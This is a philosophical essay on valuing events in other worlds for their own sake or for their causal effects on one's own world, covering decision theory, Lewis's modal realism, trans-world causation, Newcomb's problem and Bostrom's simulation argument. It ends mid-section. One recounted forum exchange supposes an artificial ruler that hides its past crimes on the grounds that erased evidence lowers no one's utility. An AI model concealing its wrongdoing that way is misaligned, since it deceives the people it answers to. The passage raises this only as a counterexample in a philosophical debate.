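# Caring about other worlds because they causally affect one's own

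## Two ways another world can matter to an agent

An agent (anyone or anything that has beliefs and makes choices) can care about events in another world for two different reasons. It may value those events for their own sake, as a person may want strangers on the other side of the globe to do well. Or it may value them only because it believes they affect its own world. The standard example of such a causal link is simulation. Suppose the known universe is a computation that somebody in another universe (the simulator) runs and can alter or switch off. The people inside then have good reason to care about the simulator's decisions, even if they don't care how the simulator's own life goes. The two kinds of concern can look the same from the outside, because both can lead an agent to hope and work for the same events.

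### Worlds, credences and utilities

Philosophers call a complete way that things could be a *possible world*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* starts with Anne working at her desk. The desk is in a house, the house is in a city, and the city is on a continent. If we keep widening the situation until it includes everything, we reach the actual world. But history could have gone differently. For example, a species that survived might have died out. Each way history could have gone is another all-inclusive situation, and so another possible world.

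*Possible worlds* (Melia, 1998) distinguishes worlds that are concrete realities, containing flesh-and-blood people, from worlds that are abstract objects, which, like numbers, have no location or causal powers. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes or fears that another world will affect theirs, because an abstract object cannot cause anything, such as a computer switching off.

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants, a possible world is usually just a scenario that the agent cannot rule out. Someone who does not know whether it will rain tomorrow considers both wet and dry scenarios, but need not suppose that the ones that don't come true exist anywhere. A simulator's universe, by contrast, would have to be a real place. These two meanings of "world" are compatible because a complete scenario covers everything there is, including what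 happens in any other universes.

The agent spreads its belief over these scenarios. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a *utility* is a number for how good the agent takes something to be. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the usual framework, which has a credence function over the worlds that the agent cannot rule out and a value function that gives each complete world a number. An option's *expected utility* is the average value of the worlds in which the agent takes that option, with each world weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is, supposing it takes the option. For example, a student in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is deciding whether to study for an exam. She gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying means having no fun beforehand, in which case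 a pass is worth 1 to her and a fail −8. If she has fun instead, a pass is worth 5 and a fail −2. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

She doesn't have to care about exams for their own sake. She may want to pass so that she can get a job, and want the job for some further reason. What an agent values for its own sake has *terminal* value for it, and what it values because of what it leads to has *instrumental* value. An event in another world can also have instrumental value if the agent believes that the event affects its own world. *Indirect value* is a convenient name for this case, in which the cause is in one world and the effect the agent cares about is in another.

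### Holding the home world fixed

Call the world, or the level of simulation, that an agent takes itself to live in its *home world*. Every complete scenario then has two parts: $h$, which is everything that happens in the home world, and $e$, which is everything that happens elsewhere. The agent's utility is a function of both, $u(h, e)$. Its concern with other worlds is *purely indirect* when

$$u(h, e) = u(h, e') \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and for all } e \text{ and } e'.$$

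This definition means that if events in the home world are held fixed, no change elsewhere makes the whole better or worse by the agent's standards. Its utility is therefore a function of the home world alone, which we can write $v(h)$. Such an agent may still worry a great deal about simulators, because the definition constrains what it wants but leaves open its beliefs about what causes what.

The same idea gives a thought experiment, the *fixed-home test*. We hold every detail of the home world fixed, past and future, including the details that nobody will ever notice, and imagine changing the other world. If the agent becomes indifferent to the change, its concern was only indirect. For example, a man might say he hopes that the simulators are happy. If he stops caring when told that his own world will go exactly the same way whether they are happy or miserable, he wanted them to be happy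 only so that they would treat his world leniently.

Some combinations of $h$ and $e$ cannot occur. If the home world is a computation on the simulator's machine, for example, it cannot exist unless someone built the machine. So the definition should cover only possible combinations, and the test should vary things that don't affect the computation, such as the simulator's mood. Kment addresses a similar problem in the theory of choice. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature together determine that an agent will keep its arm down. Raising the arm is then incompatible with those facts, which the agent would like to hold fixed while it compares its options. Kment's remedy is to rate each option on the assumption that it *is* compatible with the facts that the decision does not affect.

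An agent might also care about how worlds compare, wanting its own to be the only one with life in it, or the best one. This agent would still care about changes to other worlds if its home were held fixed, so the test classes its concern as more than indirect. That seems right, even though the agent takes pride only in its home. Its utility can't be written as a sum $v(h) + t(e)$, with one term for home and one for everything else. In *Normative reductionism*, KatjaGrace (2019) gave that name to the thesis that the value of a world's history equals the value of its parts. A commenter, cousin_it, doubted the thesis because the enjoyability of a book is not the sum of the enjoyabilities of its pages, and some human values seem to be about relationships between people. A sum keeps the arithmetic simple, but the definition of purely indirect concern doesn't require one.

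### Putting a number on indirect value

How much indirect value an event has depends on what the agent believes about causes, and the agent will often be unsure. The philosopher David Lewis devised a tool for this sort of uncertainty in 1981. In his version of causal decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes, a *dependency hypothesis* specifies in full how the things an agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what it does now. The agent has some credence in each such hypothesis $K$, and the expected utility of an act $A$ is

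$$EU(A) = \sum_K P(K)\, u(K \,\&\, A).$$

Lewis's hypotheses concern the effects of the agent's own acts. For present purposes the notion has to be wider: a complete account of what causally depends on what, whoever or whatever does the causing. Take a single event $x$ somewhere outside the home world. Let $V_K(x)$ be the expected value of the home world if $K$ is true and $x$ happens, and $V_K(\text{not-}x)$ its expected value if $K$ is true and $x$ does not happen. The indirect value of $x$ is then

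$$I(x) = \sum_K \mathrm{Cr}(K)\,\bigl[V_K(x) - V_K(\text{not-}x)\bigr].$$

Each hypothesis contributes the difference that the event would make at home if the hypothesis were true, weighted by the agent's credence in it.

Here is a worked case. An agent has a credence of 0.2 that its world is a simulation and 0.8 that it is not. (Whether anyone should take the first possibility seriously is a separate question.) The survival of its home world is worth 100 to it and the end of that world 0. At the simulator's level an event may occur, say that the simulator's employer renews the funding, and if the home world is a simulation, this would raise its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. On that hypothesis the event adds 90 − 50 = 40 to the expected value of home. On the other hypothesis it adds nothing. So

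$$I(x) = 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 0 = 8.$$

Now give the agent a second motive. Suppose that it also thinks the renewed funding a good thing in itself, because it keeps some people over there in work, and that it puts a terminal value of 3 on this. Suppose too that it is sure that the other universe exists, and doubts only whether anybody there is running its own. As the doubt grows, the two values come apart:

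| Credence in being inside the simulation | Indirect value | Terminal value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The indirect value shrinks in step with the credence and vanishes with it. The terminal value stays where it was. An argument that the home world is not a simulation would therefore end the interest of a purely indirect agent in the affair, and would leave the other agent with a smaller interest. (All of this takes for granted that one can tell an agent's credences from its values. Some writers hold that the probabilities are themselves degrees of care.)

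An agent can assign zero indirect value and still believe that influence is possible. Suppose its credence of 0.2 is divided equally between two possibilities. In the first, the renewed funding raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, as before. In the second, the funding goes to a replacement project and lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.1. The contributions are 0.1 × 40 and 0.1 × (−40), which cancel. This agent thinks it quite possible that its world's fate depends on the decision, but it has no idea which decision to hope for. If the answer could guide any of its actions, it would place a high value on finding out.

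### Influence, reach and evidence

For an event in another world to have indirect value to an agent, the agent need only give some credence to its affecting the home world. The home world doesn't have to be able to affect the other world, and thinking about the other world doesn't have to teach anyone anything. The funding decision above, for example, was worth 8 to the agent whether or not anyone in the simulation could influence it.

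To act on that value by trying to make the event happen, the agent must also be able to affect the other world. Suppose the agent can do something to impress the simulator's employer, and that this would raise the chance of renewal from 0.3 to 0.4 if the agent is in a simulation. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8 in home value, and the agent should make it if doing so gives up less home value than that. If nothing the agent does can change the event or its effects, the event adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option and so cannot change their order.

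(Knowledge of an event beyond one's control can still be useful. A farmer who cannot prevent a frost can cover the seedlings. But the farmer is then working on what the frost does at home, which is within reach, and is doing nothing about the frost.)

Influence between two places can run in only one direction. Because space is expanding, light from some very distant galaxies reaches Earth today, although no signal that leaves Earth today will ever reach them. Chen, in an online comment, recommends Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* as a guide that distinguishes the affectable universe from the observable one. An agent could also affect a world that never affects it. For example, a simulated poet might delight a simulator who has resolved never to interfere. Nothing that happens in the simulator's world then affects the poet, so the simulator's delight has no indirect value for the poet.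 If it gives the poet a reason to write, its value must be terminal.

The third, evidence, is the easiest to mistake for influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory points out that if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example based on tobacco companies' past suggestion that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone believes this, and their credence that they will get cancer is 0.8 if they smoke and 0.2 if they do not. They value smoking without cancer at 1, neither at 0, smoking with cancer at −9, and cancer without smoking at −10. Weighted by those conditional credences, the value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and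 the value of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. Learning that they will smoke would therefore be much worse news than learning that they will abstain. Yet they believe that smoking causes nothing bad, and that with or without the gene, they are better off by 1 if they smoke.

The same thing can happen between worlds. Suppose somebody works out, from theory alone, that intelligent life usually survives its first million years in a sealed-off universe with the same laws as this one. That would be good news for humanity, but survival there has no indirect value here because it has no effect on humanity. The terms $V_K(x)$ and $V_K(\text{not-}x)$ must therefore measure what the event would cause in the agent's own world, and the credences in the formula are those the agent has before learning whether the event occurred. Evidential decision theory allows an agent to choose an act for what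 it indicates, while causal decision theory does not. The definition of indirect value is neutral on this dispute and only reserves the term for causal effects.

### Can only what affects an agent matter to it?

Some people deny that there are two kinds of concern with other worlds, because they think nothing can matter to an agent unless it affects that agent. If they are right, nobody can terminally value a universe that never affects their own.

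In an exchange under the online post *To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism*, a commenter stated the view bluntly. The post describes a principle of indifference, according to which altruists should care about people unrelated to them as much as about people related to them. The commenter called this plainly false, arguing that value is a relation between a thing and whoever values it, and that the relation exists only if the thing causally affects the valuer. On this account, value should decrease with causal distance, and it would be irrational to care as much about somebody beyond the observable universe as about one's own family. The commenter asked how something with no causal influence on a person could affect that person's quality of life.

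Perhaps another world couldn't affect an agent's quality of life without causally affecting the agent's own world. But quality of life is only about how well things go for the agent, and people have preferences about much else. A man can prefer that his sister not suffer even if he will never hear about her suffering and it makes his life no worse.

In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Dagon maintained that an agent's utility cannot differ without some perceptible difference. gjm replied with a hypothetical in which someone is going to shoot him and will then either murder a million other people or not. He will be dead, so he will never know which. He prefers that the million live, and he would accept a slap in the face beforehand to save them. He would refuse the slap if it got him only a convincing lie that they would be spared. He said that his utility function takes states of the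 world as its input, not states of his own experience. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* notes that if utility is a function of worlds, preferences need not depend only on what the agent observes.

A third participant, Gurkenglas, imagined an artificial ruler that covers up its past crimes on the ground that they cannot lower anyone's utility once the evidence is gone. Dagon agreed that they cannot once every trace is gone, but conceded that people commonly make choices based on things they can never perceive, and called such preferences harmless but silly. Lukas Finnveden, who had suggested treating "preference" as shorthand for whatever an agent is optimising for, observed that calling a preference silly is different from saying that it cannot exist. Economists and many philosophers already use "utility" for any ranking of worlds, whether or not the agent will ever learn which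 world it got.

gjm's example refutes the principle that was supposed to make caring about other worlds impossible, but the victims in it live in his own world, so it does not by itself show that anybody cares about a different one. Some people say they do. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes "universe-wide values". A person with such values cares about what happens beyond the reach of any signal to or from Earth, so much that if their acts could have a large enough impact there, that impact would determine which acts were best.

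In the exchange about altruism, a separate objection to the idea that value should fall off with causal distance was that it counts an agent's limited influence twice. Expected utility already accounts for how much an agent can do, because it multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act. Suppose that two strangers are each worth 10 to an agent, and that a day's effort has a 0.5 chance of saving the near one and a 0.05 chance of saving the far one. The effort is worth 5 for the near stranger and 0.5 for the far one, a ratio of ten to one. If the agent first divides the far stranger's value by ten because of the distance, the ratio becomes a hundred to one.

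This is a good reply if "causal distance" measures how much the agent can affect the thing. The commenter seems to have meant how much the thing can affect the agent, as the person who replied noticed. On that reading, the complaint about double counting still holds for indirect value, because $V_K(x) - V_K(\text{not-}x)$ already includes the strength of the effect on the home world, and a further discount would count it again. The complaint does not hold for terminal value, because a person who simply cares less about whatever affects them less has counted nothing twice, and we can write down a consistent utility function for them. But they lack a reason for anyone else to share this preference, and the commenter offered none beyond asserting that value is like that.

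Even if something must affect an agent in order to matter to them, it could matter for reasons other than that effect. For example, a simulator affects the people in the simulation, so this view would allow them to value the simulator's happiness for its own sake. The view would exclude only worlds with no causal contact at all.

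## Worlds with no causal contact: David Lewis's modal realism

Modal realism is the thesis that every possible world exists. David Lewis, who defended it in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), held that a possible world is a whole universe and that ours is one of a vast number of them. Bricker (2014) explains in *David Lewis* that donkeys talk and pigs fly in some of the others, and that those donkeys and pigs are as real as ours. On this view, if you could have done something but didn't, somebody in another world does it. Lewis called that person your *counterpart*, someone just like you until shortly before the moment in question, whose life then goes differently.

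Lewis also held that nothing in one world affects anything in another. If he is right, other worlds contain an enormous amount of happiness and misery that can have no indirect value for anyone here, so a person who cares about it must care about it for its own sake.

Lewis believed in all these worlds because they are useful. With them, "there could be blue swans" means that some world contains blue swans, and "swans must be birds" means that in every world all the swans are birds. Possibility and necessity, which are hard to explain in other terms, can then be explained with the ordinary words "some" and "all". Lewis compared the usefulness of worlds to that of sets in mathematics. He did not think the case was conclusive. It depends on the assumption that a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true, and Bricker notes that Lewis never questioned this. Other philosophers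 at first responded with "incredulous stares", and only later with arguments.

### What makes two things part of one world

If all the worlds are real places, something has to determine where one ends and another begins. For Lewis, two things are *worldmates*, or parts of the same world, if and only if every part of one is at some distance in space or time from every part of the other. A world is a whole whose parts are all related in this way to each other and to nothing else.

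A galaxy so remote that no signal will ever pass between it and Earth still lies at some distance and in some direction from here, so it belongs to our world. People who care about what happens beyond the reach of any signal may therefore not be caring about another world in Lewis's sense.

For Lewis, our world has no special status. He held that "actual" refers to whichever world the speaker is in, just as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. If being actual were instead a special property that only our world had, our counterparts in other worlds would have the same evidence for having it as we do, and they would be wrong. We could not know that we were not in their position. Lewis thought this doubt was absurd. On his account, you know trivially that you are actual, just as you know that you are here.

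The definition of a world also has problems. Bricker asks whether relations that are neither spatial nor temporal could unify a world, and notes that even in our world, it is controversial whether things in the quantum domain stand in anything like spatiotemporal relations. *David Lewis, On the Plurality of Worlds* notes that Lewis officially allowed for relations "suitably analogous" to spatiotemporal ones. Bricker (2014), in *Isolation and Unification*, goes further and lets other kinds of relation unify a world as long as nothing at all connects it to any other world.

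*Island universes* are regions of a single reality with no connection in space, time or causation. (Astronomers once used the phrase for galaxies, which are isolated only relative to each other, as *Island Universes* (2013) remarks.) It seems possible for reality to contain two such regions, but Lewis has to say that it is impossible. On his definition they would be two worlds, so no world contains both, and he takes "possible" to mean "true in some world". Bricker thinks this is awkward for Lewis, because other principles Lewis accepts seem to imply that island universes are possible.

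### Could an event in one world cause an event in another?

Lewis derived the claim that worlds have no effect on each other from his theory of causation, which Baltimore (2011) sets out in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*. On this theory, an event $E$ causally depends on an event $C$ if $E$ would not have occurred had $C$ not occurred. $C$ causes $E$ if a chain of such dependences leads from $C$ to $E$. Whether $E$ would have occurred without $C$ depends on what happens in the possible worlds without $C$ that are most similar to the one where the events took place. For example, a stone broke a window if, roughly, the window stays whole in the worlds most like ours in which nobody threw the stone.

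Suppose that $C$ happens in a world $W_C$ and $E$ in a different world $W_E$. Lewis asked in which world the statement "had $C$ not occurred, $E$ would not have occurred" would be true. It is false at $W_E$, because the closest world without $C$ is $W_E$ itself, where $E$ occurs. If we start from $W_C$ instead, $E$ is already missing, so we can't learn anything about what $C$ did from the absence of $E$ in neighbouring worlds.

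Lewis also considered starting from both worlds at once. We would look for the pairs of worlds closest to the pair $\langle W_C, W_E \rangle$ in which $C$ does not occur in the first member, and see whether $E$ occurs in the second. He thought that this test made sense but would never show that $E$ depends on $C$. We have to replace $W_C$ to remove $C$, but we can keep $W_E$, and no world is closer to $W_E$ than $W_E$ itself. So the second member of the closest pair is always $W_E$, where $E$ still occurs.

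This argument depends on Lewis's theory of causation. Anyone who thinks causation is something else, such as the transfer of energy between things, needs a different argument for the isolation of worlds. That argument may not be hard to find, since energy presumably has to travel through some space.

In 2012 Eduardo García-Ramírez argued that Lewis's theory does allow causation between worlds. He counted this against the theory because he assumed that such causation is impossible. *Trans-World Causation Revisited* (Barceló Aspeitia 2014) reconstructs the argument and then rejects it. The argument's central idea is that we compare pairs both by comparing their members one by one, the only comparison Lewis made, and by comparing how the members of each pair are related to each other. For example, two pairs of identical twins are alike because the twins in each pair look like each other, even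 if no twin in one pair looks like a twin in the other. Possible worlds are also related to each other, because they resemble each other to different degrees.

Torza (2014), in *What Trans-World Causation Could and Could Not Be*, represents worlds by strings of heads and tails, and the same device makes García-Ramírez's idea easy to see. Let $W_C$ and $W_E$ each consist of ten coin tosses, all heads. $C$ is the first toss landing heads in $W_C$, and $E$ is the first toss landing heads in $W_E$. Measure the distance between two worlds by the number of tosses that differ. To remove $C$ we must change the first toss in $W_C$ to tails, and then there are two natural things to do with the other world:

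| New pair | Tosses changed in the members | Change in the distance between the members |
|---|---|---|
| Leave $W_E$ alone, so $E$ occurs | 1 | 1 |
| Change its first toss too, so $E$ does not occur | 2 | 0 |

Suppose each changed toss has a weight of $m$, and each unit of change in the distance between the members has a weight of $r$. Leaving $W_E$ alone then has a total weight of $m + r$, and changing it has a total weight of $2m$. If $r$ is greater than $m$, changing $W_E$ has the smaller total, so $E$ would not have occurred without $C$. $C$ therefore causes $E$, even though $E$ is in a world with which $C$ has no contact. If $r$ is smaller than $m$, Lewis's verdict still holds.

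Barceló Aspeitia objects that nothing in Lewis's theory determines how to set these weights. García-Ramírez explained what happens when one pair is closer than another in both respects, but not what happens when the respects conflict, as they must for causation between worlds. If we require the members of a pair to be similar, Lewis's argument applies again, because no other world can resemble $W_E$ more than $W_E$ resembles itself.

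Letting the relation between the members decide how close two pairs are also fails, because it gives the wrong results about causation within a single world. We can treat one world $W$ as the pair $\langle W, W \rangle$, and a natural extension of Lewis's theory should then agree with what he says about single worlds. But every world matches itself perfectly, so $\langle X, X \rangle$ is as close as possible to $\langle W, W \rangle$ for any world $X$, including worlds where $C$ is missing and $E$ happens anyway. It follows that $C$ does not cause $E$ in $W$ unless $E$ could not possibly have occurred without $C$, so the stone would not cause the window to break.

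The remaining option is to weigh the two kinds of similarity against each other, as in the coin example. This requires knowing how much more similar one world is than another, but Lewis's theory only ranks them. Barceló Aspeitia compares it to a list of students in order of height. The list shows who is taller than whom, but we can't use it to rank pairs of students by their combined height. We could add numbers to Lewis's theory in infinitely many ways. Some would permit causation between worlds and others would exclude it, and none is more faithful to Lewis than the rest.

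If this is right, Lewis's theory of causation does not imply that causation between worlds is possible, and García-Ramírez has not refuted the theory. But this doesn't show that such causation is impossible. Lewis claimed that the isolation of worlds follows "automatically" from his account, and Barceló Aspeitia acknowledges that even one workable alternative notion of closeness would damage that claim. To keep it, Lewis needs member-by-member comparison to be the most natural way of extending his theory to pairs. It is probably the simplest way, but that isn't enough to make isolation follow automatically.

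Torza agrees that García-Ramírez's proof fails, and for a similar reason. The proof assumes that similarity between worlds comes in measurable degrees, like temperature. Torza then offers a new proof that causation between worlds is possible, based on four assumptions: Lewis's analysis of causation; *plenitude*, the principle that there is a world for every way a world could be; the principle that any two things, however unrelated, make up a further thing; and the view that laws of nature are whatever generalisations figure in the best overall theory of the facts. These might combine in roughly the following way. Two worlds make up a larger whole, which may have regularities of its own. If one of those regularities counts as a law, then removing $C$ from one world while respecting the law could mean removing $E$ from the other. Torza concludes only that the four assumptions conflict with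 the isolation of worlds. Lewis accepted the assumptions and the isolation of worlds, so he would have to give up at least one of these claims, but he could choose which.

Baltimore raises another objection, based on Lewis's view that absences can be causes. On that view, a gardener's failure to water a plant causes it to die, because it would have lived if he had watered it. Baltimore once forgot to water his own lawn, and parts of it wilted. If Santa Claus had watered it, it would not have wilted. Santa is a possible being, so on Lewis's view he exists in some other world, and he seems to be causally responsible for a wilted lawn in ours. This time, Lewis's question of where the counterfactual is true is easy to answer, because it is true in our world. Lewis had said he would make causal isolation part of the definition of a world if necessary, but that would not answer this objection.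 It would put Santa and the lawn in the same world, and the worlds would threaten to merge into one.

Baltimore may have found an inconsistency in Lewis's theory, but Santa's omission would not give his world any indirect value for the owner of the lawn. The lawn wilts however well or badly Santa's world goes, and whether he is generous or a miser, so $V_K(x)$ and $V_K(\text{not-}x)$ are equal for every event $x$ that takes place there. The relevant fact, that nobody watered the lawn here, is about our world.

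(Even stating that worlds are isolated is tricky for philosophers who think, unlike Lewis, that one and the same event can occur in several worlds. *No Transworld Causation?* uses the death of Rasputin, who drowned but might have died of cyanide. If the same death occurs in both worlds, then the drowning in our world caused an event that also exists in another one, and a simple ban on causes and effects in different worlds would forbid it. Yet no influence has crossed from one world to the other. Lewis avoids the difficulty because his events, like his people, belong to one world each.)

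### Which world is a simulator in?

On Lewis's definition, a simulator and the people in the simulation live in the same world. If the simulated people are processes in a computer, they are where its chips are, at some distance from the simulator. They may not know this, because the program computes the space they see, and no direction in that space leads to the simulator. Somebody might therefore deny that they are at any distance from the simulator. But Lewis's view of causation leads to the same result. If things in different worlds cannot affect each other, a simulator who can switch off a simulation is in the same world as the simulation.

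So when people call the simulator's universe "another world", they must mean something smaller than a world in Lewis's sense. They may mean another level of simulation, or a universe with its own space and laws within a larger reality. In some arguments they mean a mathematical structure, such as everything a certain program computes. These uses are fine, but a proof that Lewis's worlds don't affect each other is no evidence that a simulator doesn't affect us.

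It does settle the indirect value of Lewis's other worlds, which is zero for anyone who is sure that he was right about isolation.

### Why prevent an evil that happens somewhere anyway?

If modal realism is true, people in other worlds really suffer. In *Theories of Actuality*, Adams (1974) asked what would then be wrong with bringing about an evil, given that it will occur in some other world if it does not occur in this one. He doubted that Lewis's account of "actual" could give an ethically satisfying answer. Adams thought that being actual was an absolute status, and that Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz differ in more than how they are related to us. He also thought that our values reflect this, since we may be moved by a fictional character's sorrows, but we don't really believe it is bad that evils occur in a merely possible world.

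Lewis replied that the objection mistakes what people want. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, illustrates this with a lottery. A ticket buyer knows that if they do not win, someone else will, but this is no comfort because they want to win *themselves*. Such wants are *egocentric*, meaning they are about the person who has them, but they need not be selfish. In the moral case, Lewis said that a virtuous person does not want to be "a causal source of evil", and that evils in other worlds "aren't your evils" because you did not cause them.

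Lewis added that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be one way rather than another, because it could not have been different. This is a problem for the fixed-home test, in which we hold everything at home fixed and imagine a change elsewhere. If Lewis is right, no such change is possible. There is only one $e$ for each $h$, so the condition $u(h, e) = u(h, e')$ holds trivially, and every agent would count as having purely indirect concern.

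We can repair the test by applying it to scenarios that the agent cannot rule out, whether or not they are possible in Lewis's sense. For example, if someone unsure about modal realism would be sorry to learn that all the unhappy people in other worlds really exist, even though nothing in their own world would be different, they place terminal value on those people's lives.

Lewis's reply does not help that person much. It requires no contact between worlds, since the only causation it involves is between an agent and the evils in the agent's own world. But it requires partiality, because it gives people a special concern with what they themselves do and undergo. Lewis accepted that especially pure utilitarians still had a problem. If morality consists in maximizing the total good, wherever and to whomever it occurs, and the total over all worlds is fixed, then morality has no point. Cresswell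 finds Lewis's reply convincing for lotteries but strange for morality. He points out that when people say of poverty in distant countries that we are responsible for our own, they are taking a substantive moral position, which some people reject.

Pure utilitarians have a similar problem without modal realism. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Infinite Ethics* that, according to modern cosmology, the universe may well contain infinitely many happy and sad people. If we add up value across an infinite universe, a finite good deed seems to leave the total unchanged, so it appears not to matter what anyone does. A rescue still changes that universe, even though the total seems to stay the same, whereas Lewis's whole system of worlds is the same whatever anyone does.

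### The drowning children

Cresswell quotes at length an argument against modal realism that Mark Heller developed from Adams's question. It begins with a drowning child called Righty. Roz can easily row out and save her, and nobody else can. Obviously Roz must do it, and Heller thinks any metaphysical theory on which she need not is wrong.

Heller then adds a second drowning child, Lefty, on the distant planet Faarov, whom only Lisa can save. Roz and Lisa are in identical states of mind. Whether each decides on a rescue depends on the spin of an electron in her brain, and a law of nature ensures that the two electrons always have opposite spins. Lisa will therefore save Lefty if and only if Roz lets Righty drown, so exactly one child will survive whatever Roz does. Heller thinks that Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty. He also thinks that modal realism puts all of us in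 this situation all the time, because whenever you save a child, a counterpart of yours lets one drown.

A defender of Lewis could concede this and deny that it matters. When we make ordinary moral judgements, we consider only the people in our own world, much as someone who says there is no milk left is ignoring the milk in the shops. By that standard, Roz must save Righty, as common sense says. If we consider every world, common sense may be mistaken, but people who share Lewis's moral outlook have little reason to care. The same defence rebuts the odd suggestion that Roz should regret a successful rescue because it meant that a child drowned in another world. This defence doesn't require contact between worlds either. But it assumes that we may ignore people in other worlds, and anyone who cares about them impartially will want to know why.

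Cresswell's own reply is more ambitious, since he wants to show that modal realism has no moral consequences at all. Modal realism is partly a theory about what "possible" means, and on that theory "my counterpart saves the child" means only "I might have saved the child". Heller's supposed excuse then amounts to saying that if I don't save the child, I might have saved her, which is exactly why I am to blame. If no counterpart of mine saved her, I could not have done so, and nobody could blame me for failing.

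According to Cresswell, Heller's two planets differ from Lewis's worlds because both planets belong to the actual world. It is a contingent fact that someone on Faarov will save a child if Roz does not. Modal realism is not supposed to be a contingent theory about what our world contains. Anyone who treats it as one has assumed that it fails as an account of possibility, and so cannot use the drowning children to show that it fails.

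He supports this with a rule for obligation adapted from the philosopher Fred Feldman. You should do something if, among the worlds open to you, some world in which you do it is better than every world in which you do not. A world in which Righty lives is better than one in which she drowns, other things being equal, so Roz should save her. The rule does not depend on whether worlds are concrete or abstract.

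However, it does need a ranking of worlds. Cresswell says it doesn't matter where we get one, but it matters a good deal to an impartial modal realist. Roz must act if we rank each world by what happens inside it, but if we rank each world by how well things go in the whole system of worlds, they all tie, since the system is the same from every one of them. Then no world in which Roz rescues Righty is better than every world in which she does not, and the rule gives her no obligation. So Cresswell's own answer keeps the partiality he disliked in Lewis's, in the choice of ranking. The equivalence between "in some world" and "possibly" also doesn't show that we may disregard the people there. If modal realism is true, each of them has a life, and someone might care about that whatever "possible" means.

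Cresswell grants that Lewis may be unable to explain why a disconnected universe is a mere possibility rather than an extra part of the actual world. If he can't, modal realism fails for that reason, and the drowning children add nothing to the case against it.

### The choice as a Newcomb problem

Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, offers a reply that even impartial people can use. It draws on Newcomb's problem, a famous puzzle in decision theory.

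In *Newcomb's problem* you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

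Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by how likely it is given your choice. The expected value of taking only the opaque box is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So, on this theory, you should take one box. Causal decision theory treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Whatever credence $p$ you have that the million is already there, taking one box is worth $p$ × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. So, on this theory, you should take both, even though people who do so usually leave with less. Lewis favoured taking both.

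Hill argues that if modal realism is true, someone who could prevent an evil faces a variant of this problem. To see the resemblance, imagine just one other world, in which a counterpart of yours also stands beside a drowning child. (Lewis would say that you have countless counterparts, but one is enough for the comparison.) The number of children who survive in the two worlds together is:

| | Your counterpart saves a child | Your counterpart does not |
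|---|---|---|
| You save a child | 2 | 1 |
| You do not | 1 | 0 |

If you and your counterpart always do opposite things, exactly one child survives whatever you do, so evidential decision theory ranks your options equally. This reasoning gives Adams's question its force. But your choice does not cause your counterpart's, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not cause one of them to be empty. If we hold fixed what the counterpart does, as causal decision theory recommends, one more child survives if you act than if you don't. Hill therefore concludes that if Lewis was right about Newcomb's problem, your act does make a difference and you should prevent the evil.

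This reply requires no special concern for one's own world, since the table counts every child equally. It does depend on there being no causal contact between worlds. If saving one child caused the other to drown, as can happen when a lifeguard has only one boat, we could no longer hold the counterpart's choice fixed.

The weak point is that two of the four outcomes in the table cannot occur. Newcomb's predictor is very reliable but could make a mistake. If modal realism is true, the link between you and your counterparts holds necessarily, because the worlds together contain every way things could go. The theory therefore rules out the situation in which two children survive because you acted. Lewis's own account of counterfactuals makes this worse. The system of worlds is the same from the closest world in which you do nothing, so it seems false that fewer children in total would have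 survived if you had done nothing. A defender of Hill's conclusion could borrow Kment's remedy for predetermined choices and rate each option as if it were compatible with what the counterpart does. It is harder to say whether we may do that when the options are incompatible by necessity, and not just because of the past and the laws of nature.

The argument doesn't help someone who accepts evidential decision theory. If they also care equally about every child in every world, they will value rescuing and not rescuing equally, and would need some extra concern for the child in front of them to prefer rescuing.

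## A simulator acting on our world

Unlike the people in Lewis's other worlds, a simulator could change what happens to us. How much that should concern us depends partly on how likely we are to be in a simulation.

### Bostrom's three possibilities

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives a reason to take the idea seriously. The argument concerns *posthuman* civilisations, which have most of the technology that physical laws allow, and *ancestor-simulations*, in which such a civilisation simulates the entire mental history of people like its ancestors. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, as many philosophers of mind believe. He estimates that simulating every human mind that has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers already understand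 in outline, could do about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run the whole simulation in a millionth of a second or less.

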